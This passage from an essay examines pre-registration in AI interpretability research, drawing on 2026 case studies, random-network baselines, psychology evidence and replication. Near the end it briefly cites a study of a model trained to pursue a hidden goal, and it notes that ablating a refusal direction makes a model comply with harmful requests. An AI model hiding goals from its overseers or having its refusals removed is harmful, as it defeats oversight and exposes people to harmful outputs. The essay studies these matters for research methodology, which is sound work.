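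Riedel agreed that selective reporting was a problem that went beyond journals rejecting negative results. But Riedel thought that only compulsory pre-registration would stop it, and that no journal could impose this alone, because authors could submit their unregistered experiments to a competitor. Riedel also thought compulsory registration would be very cumbersome for exploratory science, and feasible only for cases such as the later stages of medical trials or a big disputed question that needed a decisive experiment.

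The comparison with numerical mathematics is reasonable for much of what the journal publishes. When researchers prove a theorem and then run a simulation to illustrate it, readers can check the proof, so choosing a flattering simulation does limited harm. A circuit claim has no proof, so the experiment is the only evidence, and its score depends on choices that readers did not see. Riedel was discussing foundational work and did not extend the comparison to interpretability. The exchange therefore explains why one journal has little use for registered reports, but it does not establish that the whole field has no use for them.

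Riedel's point about competing journals is also sound, but it applies to making registered reports mandatory. A journal could offer them as an option even if no other journal did. Authors who wanted the freedom to change their analysis would submit elsewhere, while those who wanted guaranteed publication would have a reason to choose that journal. An optional track would help authors show that they had not reported selectively, though it would not catch those who do so on purpose.

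Reinstein's suggestion best fits interpretability studies in which a single run is expensive and a design flaw would waste it, such as training a large set of sparse autoencoders. But researchers are also least able to run dozens of versions of these studies and keep the best one, although they can still try many metrics on the finished autoencoders. The risk of such selective reporting is higher for ablations that need little compute, but a time-stamped plan without review would suit those better.

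The journal's later statements do not suggest a change of mind. In April 2026, *An Alignment Journal: Features and policies* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues) listed the acceptance criteria among the questions still open. By September the editors had decided that a paper must be correct, give insight into intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. The last criterion would be difficult to judge before the results exist. Neither the September policies nor the journal's home page in October mentioned registered reports. The home page showed four papers under review, three about theory and one reviewing methods for controlling superintelligent AI. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the journal's opening only on 22 October, and the editors expect its scope to change as the board grows.

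### Pre-registration without a venue

The lack of venues explains why interpretability has almost no registered reports, but not why researchers so rarely register plans themselves. They can time-stamp a plan without an editor's approval, run the experiment, and mention the plan in the methods section of an ordinary conference paper.

Researchers could already time-stamp their plans when van Miltenburg and colleagues found so few registered studies in language research. If a lack of venues had been the main obstacle, we would expect many to have done so as the best substitute available. Many of the British neuropsychologists whom Binney and colleagues surveyed had registered plans, but registered reports with patients were rare. *Cortex* offered them the format, so a venue can go largely unused.

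The evidence from AI supports the same conclusion. Gundersen found nobody in AI using the registered-report option at *Royal Society Open Science*, while a NeurIPS pre-registration workshop drew enough authors to fill a volume with 23 papers. The difference may be due to who offered the format. NeurIPS is the conference that machine-learning researchers most want on their CVs, and the workshop's organisers came from the field and advertised for submissions. A general science journal gives computer scientists little reason to try the format. Even a NeurIPS workshop has limited appeal, because Riedel and colleagues observe that workshops usually provide no formal publication that helps a career, though the pre-registration workshops did.

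Venues can still affect unreviewed registration indirectly, because a registered plan may bring its author no benefit if reviewers never ask whether it exists. None of Gundersen's twenty journals awarded a badge for open research, and authors aren't prompted to consider pre-registration when a conference's forms have no question about it. Editors could fix this without reviewing any plans. The problem here is a lack of recognition, so this part of the venue argument is hard to separate from the argument about incentives.

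Only a journal or conference, however, can promise to publish a null result. In the invented payoffs of the previous section, that promise could make registration worthwhile for a researcher who would otherwise lose by it. But editors have had little reason to offer it, because hardly anyone in the field has asked. When Riedel answered the question about design-based acceptance, Riedel also invited anyone who believed that alignment research had a serious publication bias problem to explain why. Measuring that bias would require knowing which studies researchers started but never published, and there is no such record because the field seldom registers its studies.

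## What happened when interpretability studies were pre-registered

Interpretability researchers can commit to predictions without a journal's help. In 2023, Alex Turner's team in the MATS mentorship programme tried an informal version of this. Before the team published its results, Turner asked readers to write down what they expected it to find. The team was studying a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, so the network could have learned to look for the cheese, head for the corner, or do some mixture of the two.

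Turner posted a list of questions and asked readers to give probabilities. Some questions had a clear test, such as whether a probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. Others depended on the team's judgement, such as whether it would conclude that one part of the network's policy pursued the cheese and another pursued the corner.

Unlike researchers who register a plan, Turner's team had already finished the first phase of its experiments. The readers' forecasts could show how surprising the results were, which a registered plan usually does not, but they could not restrict how the team analysed its data. If most readers had given the probe a 90% chance of success, its success would have taught them little, however carefully the team had run the test. Team members also recorded their own predictions during the project to guard against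 hindsight, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. That promise addressed publication bias, but only the team's reputation enforced it.

### A prediction that came out backwards

At least ten interpretability papers from 2026 describe some of their analyses as pre-registered. Nobody has counted them systematically, so the real number may be considerably higher. Most of those with a clear record are self-registered, with plans released alongside the paper.

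*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) measured holonomy in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Holonomy is the change in an arrow's angle after someone carries it around a small loop on a curved surface without turning it. Dividing that change by the loop's area gives a measure of how curved the surface is there. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes defined by two sparse autoencoder features that were active on the current text than in planes that paired an active feature with an inactive one, because he thought curvature might be concentrated where the model represents meaning.

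His plan fixed the hypotheses, the analysis, the size of effect that would count (a 25% difference) and a rule for drawing a conclusion from each confidence interval. Across 390 passages, the planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy, with a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 36% less. His main prediction failed, and the effect in the opposite direction was large enough to matter.

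Richards plausibly suggests that the reversal occurred because the model may use strongly active directions along smoother parts of its geometry. Without the earlier record, he could have presented this explanation as his original hypothesis and the same data as its confirmation, and few readers would have had grounds to object.

He revised the plan once, before measuring any of the 390 passages. He had chosen the sample size using activity recorded at the wrong point in the model, so he repeated the calculation on passages reserved for pilot work and froze the plan again. The revised plan still contained a mistake. One check used a statistic whose usual form needs more data points than dimensions, but the study had 390 points and 2,304 dimensions. He had registered a fallback and used it, though a referee who read the plan could have pointed out the problem before the study began.

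Some of the remaining uncertainty has little to do with registration. In checks he ran afterwards, Richards found that distortion of the frame he carried around the loop, such as stretching and shearing, explained about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two types of plane. His instrument may therefore have measured more than rotation. Readers can be fairly confident that he didn't choose the analysis to suit the result, but they still don't know what caused the result.

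### Registered measures that did not work

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied feature absorption, in which a sparse autoencoder represents a family of concepts, such as fruit, with one shared direction instead of separate features for apple, banana and pear. They worked out when this should be the cheaper choice. Suppose k members of the family are active at once and the autoencoder pays a penalty λ for each feature it uses. Separate features cost λk and reproduce the activity exactly. The shared direction costs only λ, but adds an error of α²k, where α measures how far each member differs from the shared direction. The two costs are equal at

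λ<sub>c</sub> = α²k / (k − 1)

and above that penalty the shared direction is cheaper. If α² is 0.3, for example, the threshold is 0.6 when two members are active and 0.4 when four are.

For a test on a real model, Pythia-160m, the researchers registered a measure of absorption, defined as how often the same feature responded most strongly to the members of a word family. They predicted that families with a lower estimated threshold would show more absorption, giving a negative correlation. They would count a correlation of −0.6 or lower as a pass and anything above −0.3 as a refutation. The correlation across 50 word families was +0.41, which refuted the prediction.

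Family size explains much of this failure. A single feature is more likely to dominate a family of four words than a family of ten by chance. The estimated threshold also falls with family size, because Zhang and colleagues substituted the number of words in the family for k. Both are therefore higher for small families, which raises the correlation whether or not the theory is true. A simulation with random features would probably have exposed the problem before they registered the test.

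They made four dated amendments. One replaced the planned model, Gemma 2 2B, because downloading it required accepting a licence. Another changed the measure of absorption before they had used it. In the last, dated May 2026, they added a repeat of the test that included the larger Pythia-410m, and they committed to publishing the outcome. Both parts of the repeat failed too, with correlations of +0.12 and +0.49.

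Zhang and colleagues then used the 50 families to develop a different measure, based on the directions the autoencoder had learned, and froze it before testing it on new families (the explore-then-register approach). At two layers of the model they got correlations of −0.605 and −0.914, as the theory predicted. The new measure is therefore unlikely to have fitted the first 50 families just by chance. But they chose it, in a different version for each layer, after the registered measure had failed, so the result supports the theory less strongly than a success at the first attempt would have. The paper's abstract reports the successful correlations but omits the registered failure, which appears only later in the paper.

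The registered test in *Before the Choice* also failed. It measured whether a probe could tell from a model's activity where a path the model had not chosen would have led. The author ran the probe once on sealed data, and it was right on 2.0% of the paired cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice.

A follow-up used pairs of matched worlds in which the right answer was B in one and C in the other. The first plan compared the share of pairs with both answers correct to 25%, the rate expected from independent guesses. Simulations showed that this threshold was too lenient, because a probe with no information about the right answer gets both right half the time if it always gives opposite answers in the two worlds. The author corrected the threshold before collecting data. On single worlds, the probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly different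 from the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers can also make a registered test easier after seeing it fail. The plan behind *Polymorphism Is Rotation* required the predicted and measured effects of altering single components to correlate above 0.99. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five small networks. The author replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, so the test could hardly fail on the network it described. The author acknowledges this and treats only one of the paper's four thresholds as a substantive test of that network. The network missed that threshold, with an error 1.74 times the limit.

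### A label for every analysis

Researchers often train a probe to read an intermediate value, such as a running total, at the point where a model's answer begins. They conclude that the model computed the value if the probe succeeds, and that it didn't if the probe fails. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) showed that both conclusions are unsafe. Even a digit that the model merely copies from the question leaves a trace at that point, so a probe can succeed when the model computed nothing. A probe can also miss a value that is present, since an ordinary probe trained on a few dozen kinds of question read the copied digit only 12% to 27% of the time.

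The paper's last appendix lists about 70 analyses with the status and outcome of each. "Pre-registered" means the thresholds and labels were frozen before the run. Other statuses mark pilots, exploratory work, and analyses added after seeing results. Some of the added analyses carry a note that Shalev Merin had at least written down how to interpret the result before running them.

Readers can use the list to follow changes that they probably couldn't see in an ordinary paper. In one study, the model's activity had to beat a baseline by 0.15, but the margin was 0.118. The next study's threshold, set after that near miss, was 0.025. The results on word problems passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one, and the appendix records both facts.

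The list also includes a failure of one of the paper's own tests. Shalev Merin had designed a test for whether a model had computed a value, then tried it one token before the model wrote the value down. The model must already have computed the value by then, but the test did not detect it. Shalev Merin replaced the test, set the new one's passing threshold using 420 simulated cases in which no value had been computed, and froze it before trying it on new problems. The new test passed two of these checks. A third had been unusable because the model answered only 78% of its problems correctly, below the required 80%, and Shalev Merin chose a substitute model after learning this.

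Frozen code can also contain mistakes. In one study, the registered document required 50% accuracy from the model, but the code still had the 90% requirement from an earlier study. Shalev Merin corrected the code after the first run.

A plan can also miss an alternative explanation that a critic would notice. One study tested whether a model that answers directly carries an intermediate result forward. Shalev Merin transplanted the model's internal state from one problem to another at five intermediate positions. The transplant produced the answer expected from a carried result in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. A review of the draft found that both problems in each pair had the same answer, so the test could not detect a model that was carrying the finished answer. Shalev Merin registered another study using pairs with different answers, and the transplant worked in about 8% of them. The plan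 required at least 10% to conclude that the model carried something and an upper bound below 2% to conclude that it didn't, so the verdict was "unclear". Without those thresholds, a researcher could easily have described 8% as either a small effect or almost none.

### Decisions that a plan left open

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared how six versions of Gemma 2 represent 171 emotions. The models came in three sizes, each before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In all six, the main direction of variation among the emotions tracks valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the next tracks arousal (how intense it is). Hollowell locked his predictions on 20 July 2026, along with minimum sizes for many of the effects, and several of the predictions failed.

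| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The main direction's share of the variation rises with model size | It fell from 31.6% to 26.7% in the untuned models |
| The arousal correlation rises with model size | It rose by 0.17 and 0.22, above the floor of 0.15, but the rise was not significant after correction |
| Tuning raises the valence correlation | It rose by 0.056, below the floor |
| Tuning raises the arousal correlation | It fell by 0.083, less than the floor |

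One result did clear its floor. Tuning appeared to make the geometry more stable across the later layers, by 0.014 against a floor of 0.01, but the effect disappeared when Hollowell removed the last layer of the largest models from the calculation. That layer was unusual in the largest untuned model, and the registered test could not distinguish one odd layer from a general trend.

He also lists 20 registered items that he reported differently from the plan, reported only in part or left out. The most important gap is that he registered a plan to correct for running many tests without specifying which tests belonged to each group. The correction is stricter for larger groups, so a researcher who knows the results can make one significant by leaving other tests out of its group. Hollowell chose the groups on 25 July, after measuring every model but before grading any comparison. By then, he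 could have worked out the size of many effects by subtracting one measurement from another. Nothing suggests that he took advantage of this, and he classes these choices as less firmly committed than the registered ones.

Some papers register only part of the work. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied how researchers use language models to score explanations of sparse-autoencoder features. In one common test, the scoring model receives a passage with some words marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the middle word-piece was marked, without using the explanation, scored 0.979. The language models scored 0.838, and guessing gives 0.5.

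Chen registered this analysis of 500 features after measuring a related rule on 50 features, and the paper says which results came first. The related rule scored 0.723 on the 50 and 0.732 on the 500, so the early result was not misleading. A bigger uncertainty is that the stored data don't show which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the negative examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer beat the language models on significantly more runs.

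Researchers can avoid suspicion that they chose convenient thresholds by using thresholds someone else set. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran an experiment for which an outside research agenda had already specified the data, the training method and the definitions of success. The experiment tested when a sparse autoencoder recovers a known set of artificial features and when it merges them. In 200 training runs, Plascencia saw no complete recoveries and no merges.

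The outside plan, however, required a lot of computing time. Plascencia measured only ten of its 165 combinations of settings, most of which took about ten hours each on a graphics card. A faster training method that departed from the plan covered all 165 and again produced no recoveries or merges. The plan also had a flaw, because the setting that controls how often one feature depends on another also makes some features rarer. Plascencia followed the plan as written and pointed out the problem.

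### Who registers these studies

Most of the authors work alone. Richards and Shalev Merin describe themselves as independent researchers, and Plascencia gives no institution. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* is also by a self-described independent researcher. Hollowell is at the University of North Carolina, Zhang and colleagues are at Hubei University, and *Before the Choice* comes from an engineering school in Montreal. Chen lists a company called Dimension Gate. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues, at Cambridge and two universities in Sydney, registered tests of a theory about when separately trained networks represent things alike. The main predictions held in the simplified models that the theory describes, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

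None of these papers comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although several depend on models or tools that Google released. Independent researchers may have more to gain from registering. Nanda observed that readers need to trust an author before they take a null result seriously, and a public plan is one way for a little-known author to earn that trust. Independent researchers may also face less pressure to publish conference papers. Both explanations are guesses, since the papers do not discuss their authors' motives.

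These studies make it hard to argue that registration is impractical in interpretability. Zhang and colleagues used less than two hours of computing on one graphics card and still kept a plan with dated amendments. Shalev Merin registered one study after another as each result raised a new question, so a plan can fit into research that changes direction often. But these researchers all chose to register, so their experience is little evidence of whether registration would be practical for a large team racing a competitor or preparing results for a model's release.

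Pre-registration still looks very rare in interpretability research. The field has hundreds of researchers, and even several times the ten papers found would be a tiny part of a year's output. Many of the ten date from July or later, which could mean that pre-registration is spreading, or only that recent papers are easier to find.

### How AI agents change the cost

Richards reports using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to discuss the design, write and check code, criticise the results and edit the manuscript, sometimes having one check another. He says that he set the hypotheses, threshold, design and analysis himself. Hollowell used Claude to write the 205,200 short stories from which he measured the emotions. He also gave his graded claims to Claude sessions that had not seen the original work and told them to try to refute each claim by recalculating it from the data. Seven such audits reproduced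 every number that the paper took from the files they checked. Hollowell notes that the same family of models had run the original analyses, so the audits could miss the same errors.

Neither account describes an agent carrying out a whole study alone. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used AI.

An agent can turn a rough hypothesis into a plan with a metric, a threshold and a list of exclusions in minutes. It can also write the analysis script and simulate data to check that the threshold is sensible. Such a simulation revealed that the threshold in *Before the Choice* was too lenient, and one might have revealed the family-size effect that spoiled the registered test by Zhang and colleagues. This help could spare a researcher working alone much of the burden that psychologists complained about in surveys.

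The same agent can run many analyses before anyone writes the plan. Suppose a hypothesis is false and each analysis has a 5% chance of supporting it anyway. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses overnight, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. With 100 analyses, which a person working by hand would rarely get through, the chance is more than 99%. Overlap between the analyses would again lower these chances. The researcher could then ask the agent to write a plan for the successful analysis, register the plan and rerun the analysis.

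This can also happen by accident. An agent that is debugging a script may run it on the real data, find that one metric works badly and switch to another before the researcher reads anything. The researcher could then truthfully say they had seen no results when they registered the plan, even though the results had already influenced it. Vaccaro's template has researchers disclose pilot tests, but they can disclose only the tests they know about. Keeping a complete log of the agent's runs would help, as would denying the agent access to the test data.

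Plans that take little effort to write may also be less useful to readers. When a plan took days to write, the effort was some evidence that the author took it seriously. A long plan generated by an agent may contain commitments that its author has barely read, and the study is then likely to depart from them often. Hollowell's tables of predictions and departures are useful partly because they save readers from comparing the plan with the paper line by line, though software may eventually do that comparison.

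### What a commit proves about timing

Most self-registered plans depend on Git, a program that records successive versions of files. Each saved version, or commit, has a date and a code calculated from its contents and history. If somebody changes an old plan, the code changes, so anyone who copied the original code can easily detect tampering. But the author can set the date to anything, because it comes from the author's computer.

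| Record of the plan | Source of the date | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in a private repository | The author's computer | The author can alter the date or the history before anyone else sees it |
| Commit uploaded to a hosting service | The service's log of the upload | The author can delete the repository, and readers may have no access to the log |
| Copy in a public archive | The archive | If the copy contains both the plan and the results, its date does not show which came first |
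| Entry in an independent registry | The registry | The author may already have run the study |

Shalev Merin provides unusually good evidence of timing. The plans went into a private repository before each run or analysis, and all but two accuracy checks also reached the hosting service GitHub beforehand. A public list gives the times of each commit, its arrival on GitHub and the first run, though Shalev Merin reports being unable to recover the first-run time for five studies. The list is still the author's own account of a private repository, so a determined sceptic would want to see GitHub's records.

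Richards made his repository public and archived a copy on Zenodo. The copy contains both his plan and his measurements, so its date protects both against later changes but doesn't show which came first. Readers have to rely on the repository's history for that. Hollowell released his plan with a cryptographic hash, which would prove that the plan came before the results only if someone else had held the hash since before the results existed.

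An independent registry establishes when the author submitted the plan, and readers can check the date without understanding Git. It cannot show that the author had not yet run the experiment. A repository can give more detail on that point because it can hold the analysis code, every amendment and a log of the runs. A researcher who wants both kinds of evidence can register the plan and include the hash of the matching commit.

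A registry can also help people find studies that never become papers. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep plans private for at most four years, so others can eventually look for plans without published results, except those that researchers have withdrawn. A plan in a private repository leaves no such public record. The 2026 papers include many failed predictions, but nobody can tell how many other researchers froze a plan, disliked the result and published nothing.

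## Whether pre-registration would make interpretability findings more reliable

The 2026 papers show that interpretability researchers can pre-register their tests, but the effort is worthwhile only if it makes findings more reliable. Pre-registration mainly guards against researchers trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. If most of the field's false findings have other causes, pre-registration will do little to reduce them.

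### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was common at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. A scanner measures thousands of small volumes at once, so some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

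*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. It collects evidence that popular methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For their own demonstration, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomized version of BERT, an early language model from Google, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer were correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance test, and a probe could partly predict whether a review was positive.

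Correcting for the number of tests should remove the chance correlations, but a probe can still succeed on a random network. The network passes on information about the words it receives, so the probe can learn that "awful" signals a bad review even though the network has computed nothing useful.

The paper's remedy is to run the same method on many randomized copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

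p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to pass a 5% test if none matches the network, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks with 100 random copies each. When they predicted the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. When they predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Its random copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the model processes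 it. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's final layers still did significantly better than those of the random copies, so the model adds some knowledge of geography to what the embeddings contain.

### Which of these faults a plan would catch

Suppose a researcher pre-registers the prediction that a probe on BERT's sixth layer will identify sentiment with at least 65% accuracy. If the probe reaches that threshold, readers can be sure that nobody chose the layer after seeing the results. But a probe on a randomly initialized network might reach it too, and the researcher wouldn't find this out unless the plan included that comparison.

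*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of fault. The last column of this table describes what a registered plan could do about each.

| Fault | Example | Effect of a registered plan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A researcher tests every layer and reports one that passed by chance | Prevents it if the plan names the layer or corrects for the number of tests |
| Poor fit | Even the best available circuit misses much of the behaviour | Exposes it if the plan sets a minimum score |
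| Several explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce the behaviour | Little, unless the plan includes a test that separates them |
| The measure does not match the claim | A probe finds information that the model never uses | None, if the plan contains the same mistake |

The paper treats the third fault as the most fundamental and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Two teams could register different circuits, follow their plans exactly and both report a score of 100%.

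Additional interventions separate the explanations. If a researcher forces A to be 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs the input. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components remains. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

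The paper mentions pre-registration only briefly, as one of psychology's reforms and as something that could help interpretability findings accumulate. Its own proposal is that researchers state what they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure success. It acknowledges that they could still make these choices in a way that favours a preferred explanation. Researchers could also try several random comparisons, such as randomizing all the weights, randomizing one block or shuffling the labels, and report only those the trained network beats. Registering the comparison in advance would prevent this.

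The two remedies therefore work well together, and the random comparison adds little computation. Some versions need at most one run of the model, and none of the versions the paper proposes for trained networks requires retraining. Nobody has measured how many of interpretability's false findings come from selective analysis, which registration addresses, and how many from the other faults.

### What happened to results in other sciences

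Psychologists have the best evidence on whether registration changes published results. *An Excess of Positive Results*, a 2021 study by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. Of the registered reports, 44% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is too high to be a fair record of research, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only about 80% of them.

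The two groups of papers came mostly from different journals, which may have had different standards. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) addressed this by using ordinary papers from the same journals and periods, and counted every hypothesis. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) was a smaller study of sport and exercise science. Both again found fewer positive results in registered reports.

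Those studies covered only registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) looked at plans without prior review, which are closer to what interpretability researchers have used. It matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics and found almost no difference between the two groups.

| Comparison | Registered studies | Ordinary studies | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
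|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports, psychology (*An Excess of Positive Results*) | 71 | 152 | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports, psychology and health (O’Mahony) | 140 | 241 | 46% | 78% |
| Registered reports, sport science (Tsai and colleagues) | 10 | 59 | 54% | 79% |
| Plans without prior review, psychology (van den Akker and colleagues) | 193 | 193 | 69% | 68% |

Researchers chose whether to register in all of these comparisons, so registration may not have caused the gaps. O'Mahony notes that researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, because the journal promises to publish even a negative result. More conscientious researchers may also prefer the format. The people who coded the papers in her study knew which were registered reports and could have judged them differently.

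The result for unreviewed plans is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes differences of more than ten percentage points in either direction. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly all the results in ordinary papers, including minor ones, which probably lowered the rate of positive results in that group. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and more often justified the sample size with a calculation (55% compared with 23%). These improvements would matter less in interpretability, where data are easy to obtain.

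Most scientists think the effects studied in parapsychology do not exist, so a positive result there is probably false, as it would be in a test on a random network. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found significant results in 16% of studies on a parapsychology registry and 46.6% of unregistered studies from the same period. If the effects are not real and each study ran a single test at the 5% level, even 16% is about three times the expected rate. Here too, researchers chose for themselves whether to register their studies.

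Registered reports may also improve the quality of studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They judged the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. This is evidence against the worry that reviewing plans in advance leads to dull research, although the studies' authors had again chosen the format themselves.

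The evidence supports registered reports more strongly than unreviewed plans. Interpretability researchers have almost no access to registered reports, and those who pre-register mostly use unreviewed plans. The many failed predictions in the 2026 papers suggest that careful authors can make an unreviewed plan work, but those authors were unusual in registering at all.

### Plans that nobody checked

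A registered plan can improve a study only if the researchers follow it or disclose where they did not. Peter Clayson's team compared papers with their registered plans in EEG research, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and involves many choices about how to clean and analyse the data. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the team found 385 pre-registered studies and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of those papers fully matched their plans, and on average the papers matched 60% of the registered details.

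Clayson thinks most of these researchers were short of time and few meant to deceive anyone. Some departures also improve a study, for example when the data violate an assumption behind the planned test. But readers usually don't learn about them. The philosopher Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a review of 300 psychology papers that found frequent undisclosed departures, and another that found about half of pre-registered psychology experiments left out at least one planned hypothesis.

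In November 2023, some of pre-registration's best-known advocates, including Brian Nosek, published a paper with John Protzko and other colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 of their own new findings. They succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about half in earlier replication projects, and the team credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration. The team also said it had pre-registered its analyses, but Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who criticized the paper, could find no registration for the analysis behind the main claim. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, partly for this reason, and the team said it had made an honest mistake.

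The episode shows that even experts can call a study pre-registered when its central analysis was not, and that reviewers can miss this. But critics could establish the error only because the team had made its records public, and they have much less to check when a study is unregistered.

Interpretability reviewers would also have to check papers against their pre-registered plans, and they have less experience of doing so. A plan for a circuit study might specify the word positions, the replacement activity and the order of averaging and dividing, and departing from the plan on any of these could change the score. If reviewers don't check such details, the label "pre-registered" could make readers trust a result more than they should.

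### Maziarz's objection

Maziarz accepts that registration reduces publication bias somewhat and makes selective analysis harder. But he argues that it would not make a field's results consistent, even if every researcher wrote a complete plan and followed it. Results would still depend on small design choices, and researchers would still gain by publishing something new. They could therefore register whichever design seemed most likely to produce a novel result, which he calls "pre-hacking".

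Researchers can choose a design that favors the result they want without looking at the data early, because they often know from experience how a design affects the outcome. In one of Maziarz's examples, the control group in a drug trial receives an ordinary sugar pill. A pill that imitates the drug's side effects could make the control group improve more, which would make the drug look less effective. A company could choose the sugar pill, register the trial and follow the plan exactly.

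Interpretability researchers could use published results to choose what they register, such as the metric that gave higher scores in the study by Miller and colleagues. They can also try several designs on a similar model in an afternoon before registering one, which most psychologists cannot do.

Maziarz's second concern is that results can conflict when many teams study the same question. If 20 teams test an effect that does not exist, one of them should find it by chance at the 5% level. The results will disagree more if the teams also choose different designs. Journals may add to the disagreement, because they become more interested in contradictory findings once a positive result is well known.

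Mahale's study of GPT-2 small illustrates how pre-registered interpretability studies could still disagree. Suppose ten teams each registered one of his combinations of methods, chosen at random from those that yielded a statement about the circuit. Even if every team kept to its plan, on average about four would place the behaviour in the early layers, three would place it in the late layers, and the rest would report something else.

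Such a disagreement would still be useful. If the ten teams had not registered their plans, those who got an unexpected answer might have changed their methods until they matched the published one, and readers would have seen a false consensus. If the teams had registered their plans honestly, the disagreement would show that the conclusion depends on the method. Maziarz's argument also applies less to questions that only one team has studied, which are probably common in a field that rewards novelty.

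One alternative he lists is to run every defensible analysis and report the full range of results. This suits interpretability unusually well because Mahale could run thousands of combinations on one model, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit new participants to vary an experiment's design. A researcher could register the set of analyses and a rule for drawing a conclusion from them, such as requiring at least 90% to agree.

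Maziarz is also right that registration doesn't change incentives. In the invented payoff example, registering left a researcher worse off unless readers or journals changed how they rewarded the result, and a registered plan doesn't make them do that.

### Replication and held-out tests as substitutes

Interpretability experiments are often far cheaper to repeat than clinical trials. Suppose a team tries 20 analyses of a false hypothesis and publishes one that passed a test at the 5% significance level by chance. A second team that repeats that analysis on new prompts has only a 5% chance of getting the same result. The second team doesn't need to know how many analyses the first one tried, so replication can correct for selective analysis without pre-registration.

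Researchers register their own studies, but replication depends on other people, who get little credit for the work. It can also be slow to correct errors. The correction to the 26-head circuit's score, for example, took two years. Outsiders also cannot replicate studies of a company's unreleased model, or of a released one whose weights are secret.

Replication, like pre-registration, can miss a result that is repeatable but misleading. A probe that finds sentiment in a network with random weights will probably find it again on new sentences, because the result is not due to chance. To expose the problem, the team repeating the study has to add a comparison that the first team left out.

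A held-out test could also substitute for pre-registration. An organiser could keep some prompts secret and ask each team to predict how particular interventions would change the model's answers on them. Teams could not test their claims on these prompts beforehand, so this would give better evidence than a registry does that the predictions came before the results. The organiser would also choose the metric, so teams could not pick a flattering one.

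This protection would weaken if teams could submit repeatedly, because they could adjust their claims until the score improved. Someone would also have to build a new test for each type of claim, so a registered plan is more practical for a question that only one team is asking.

### Proxy tasks

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind favours a different check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal. The team adopted this view partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them reproduce a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. In hindsight, the team did not know how accurate they had to be to be useful, so it learned little from the improvements.

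Proxy tasks can also test whether researchers understand a model. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Another proxy task is predicting a model's behaviour. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

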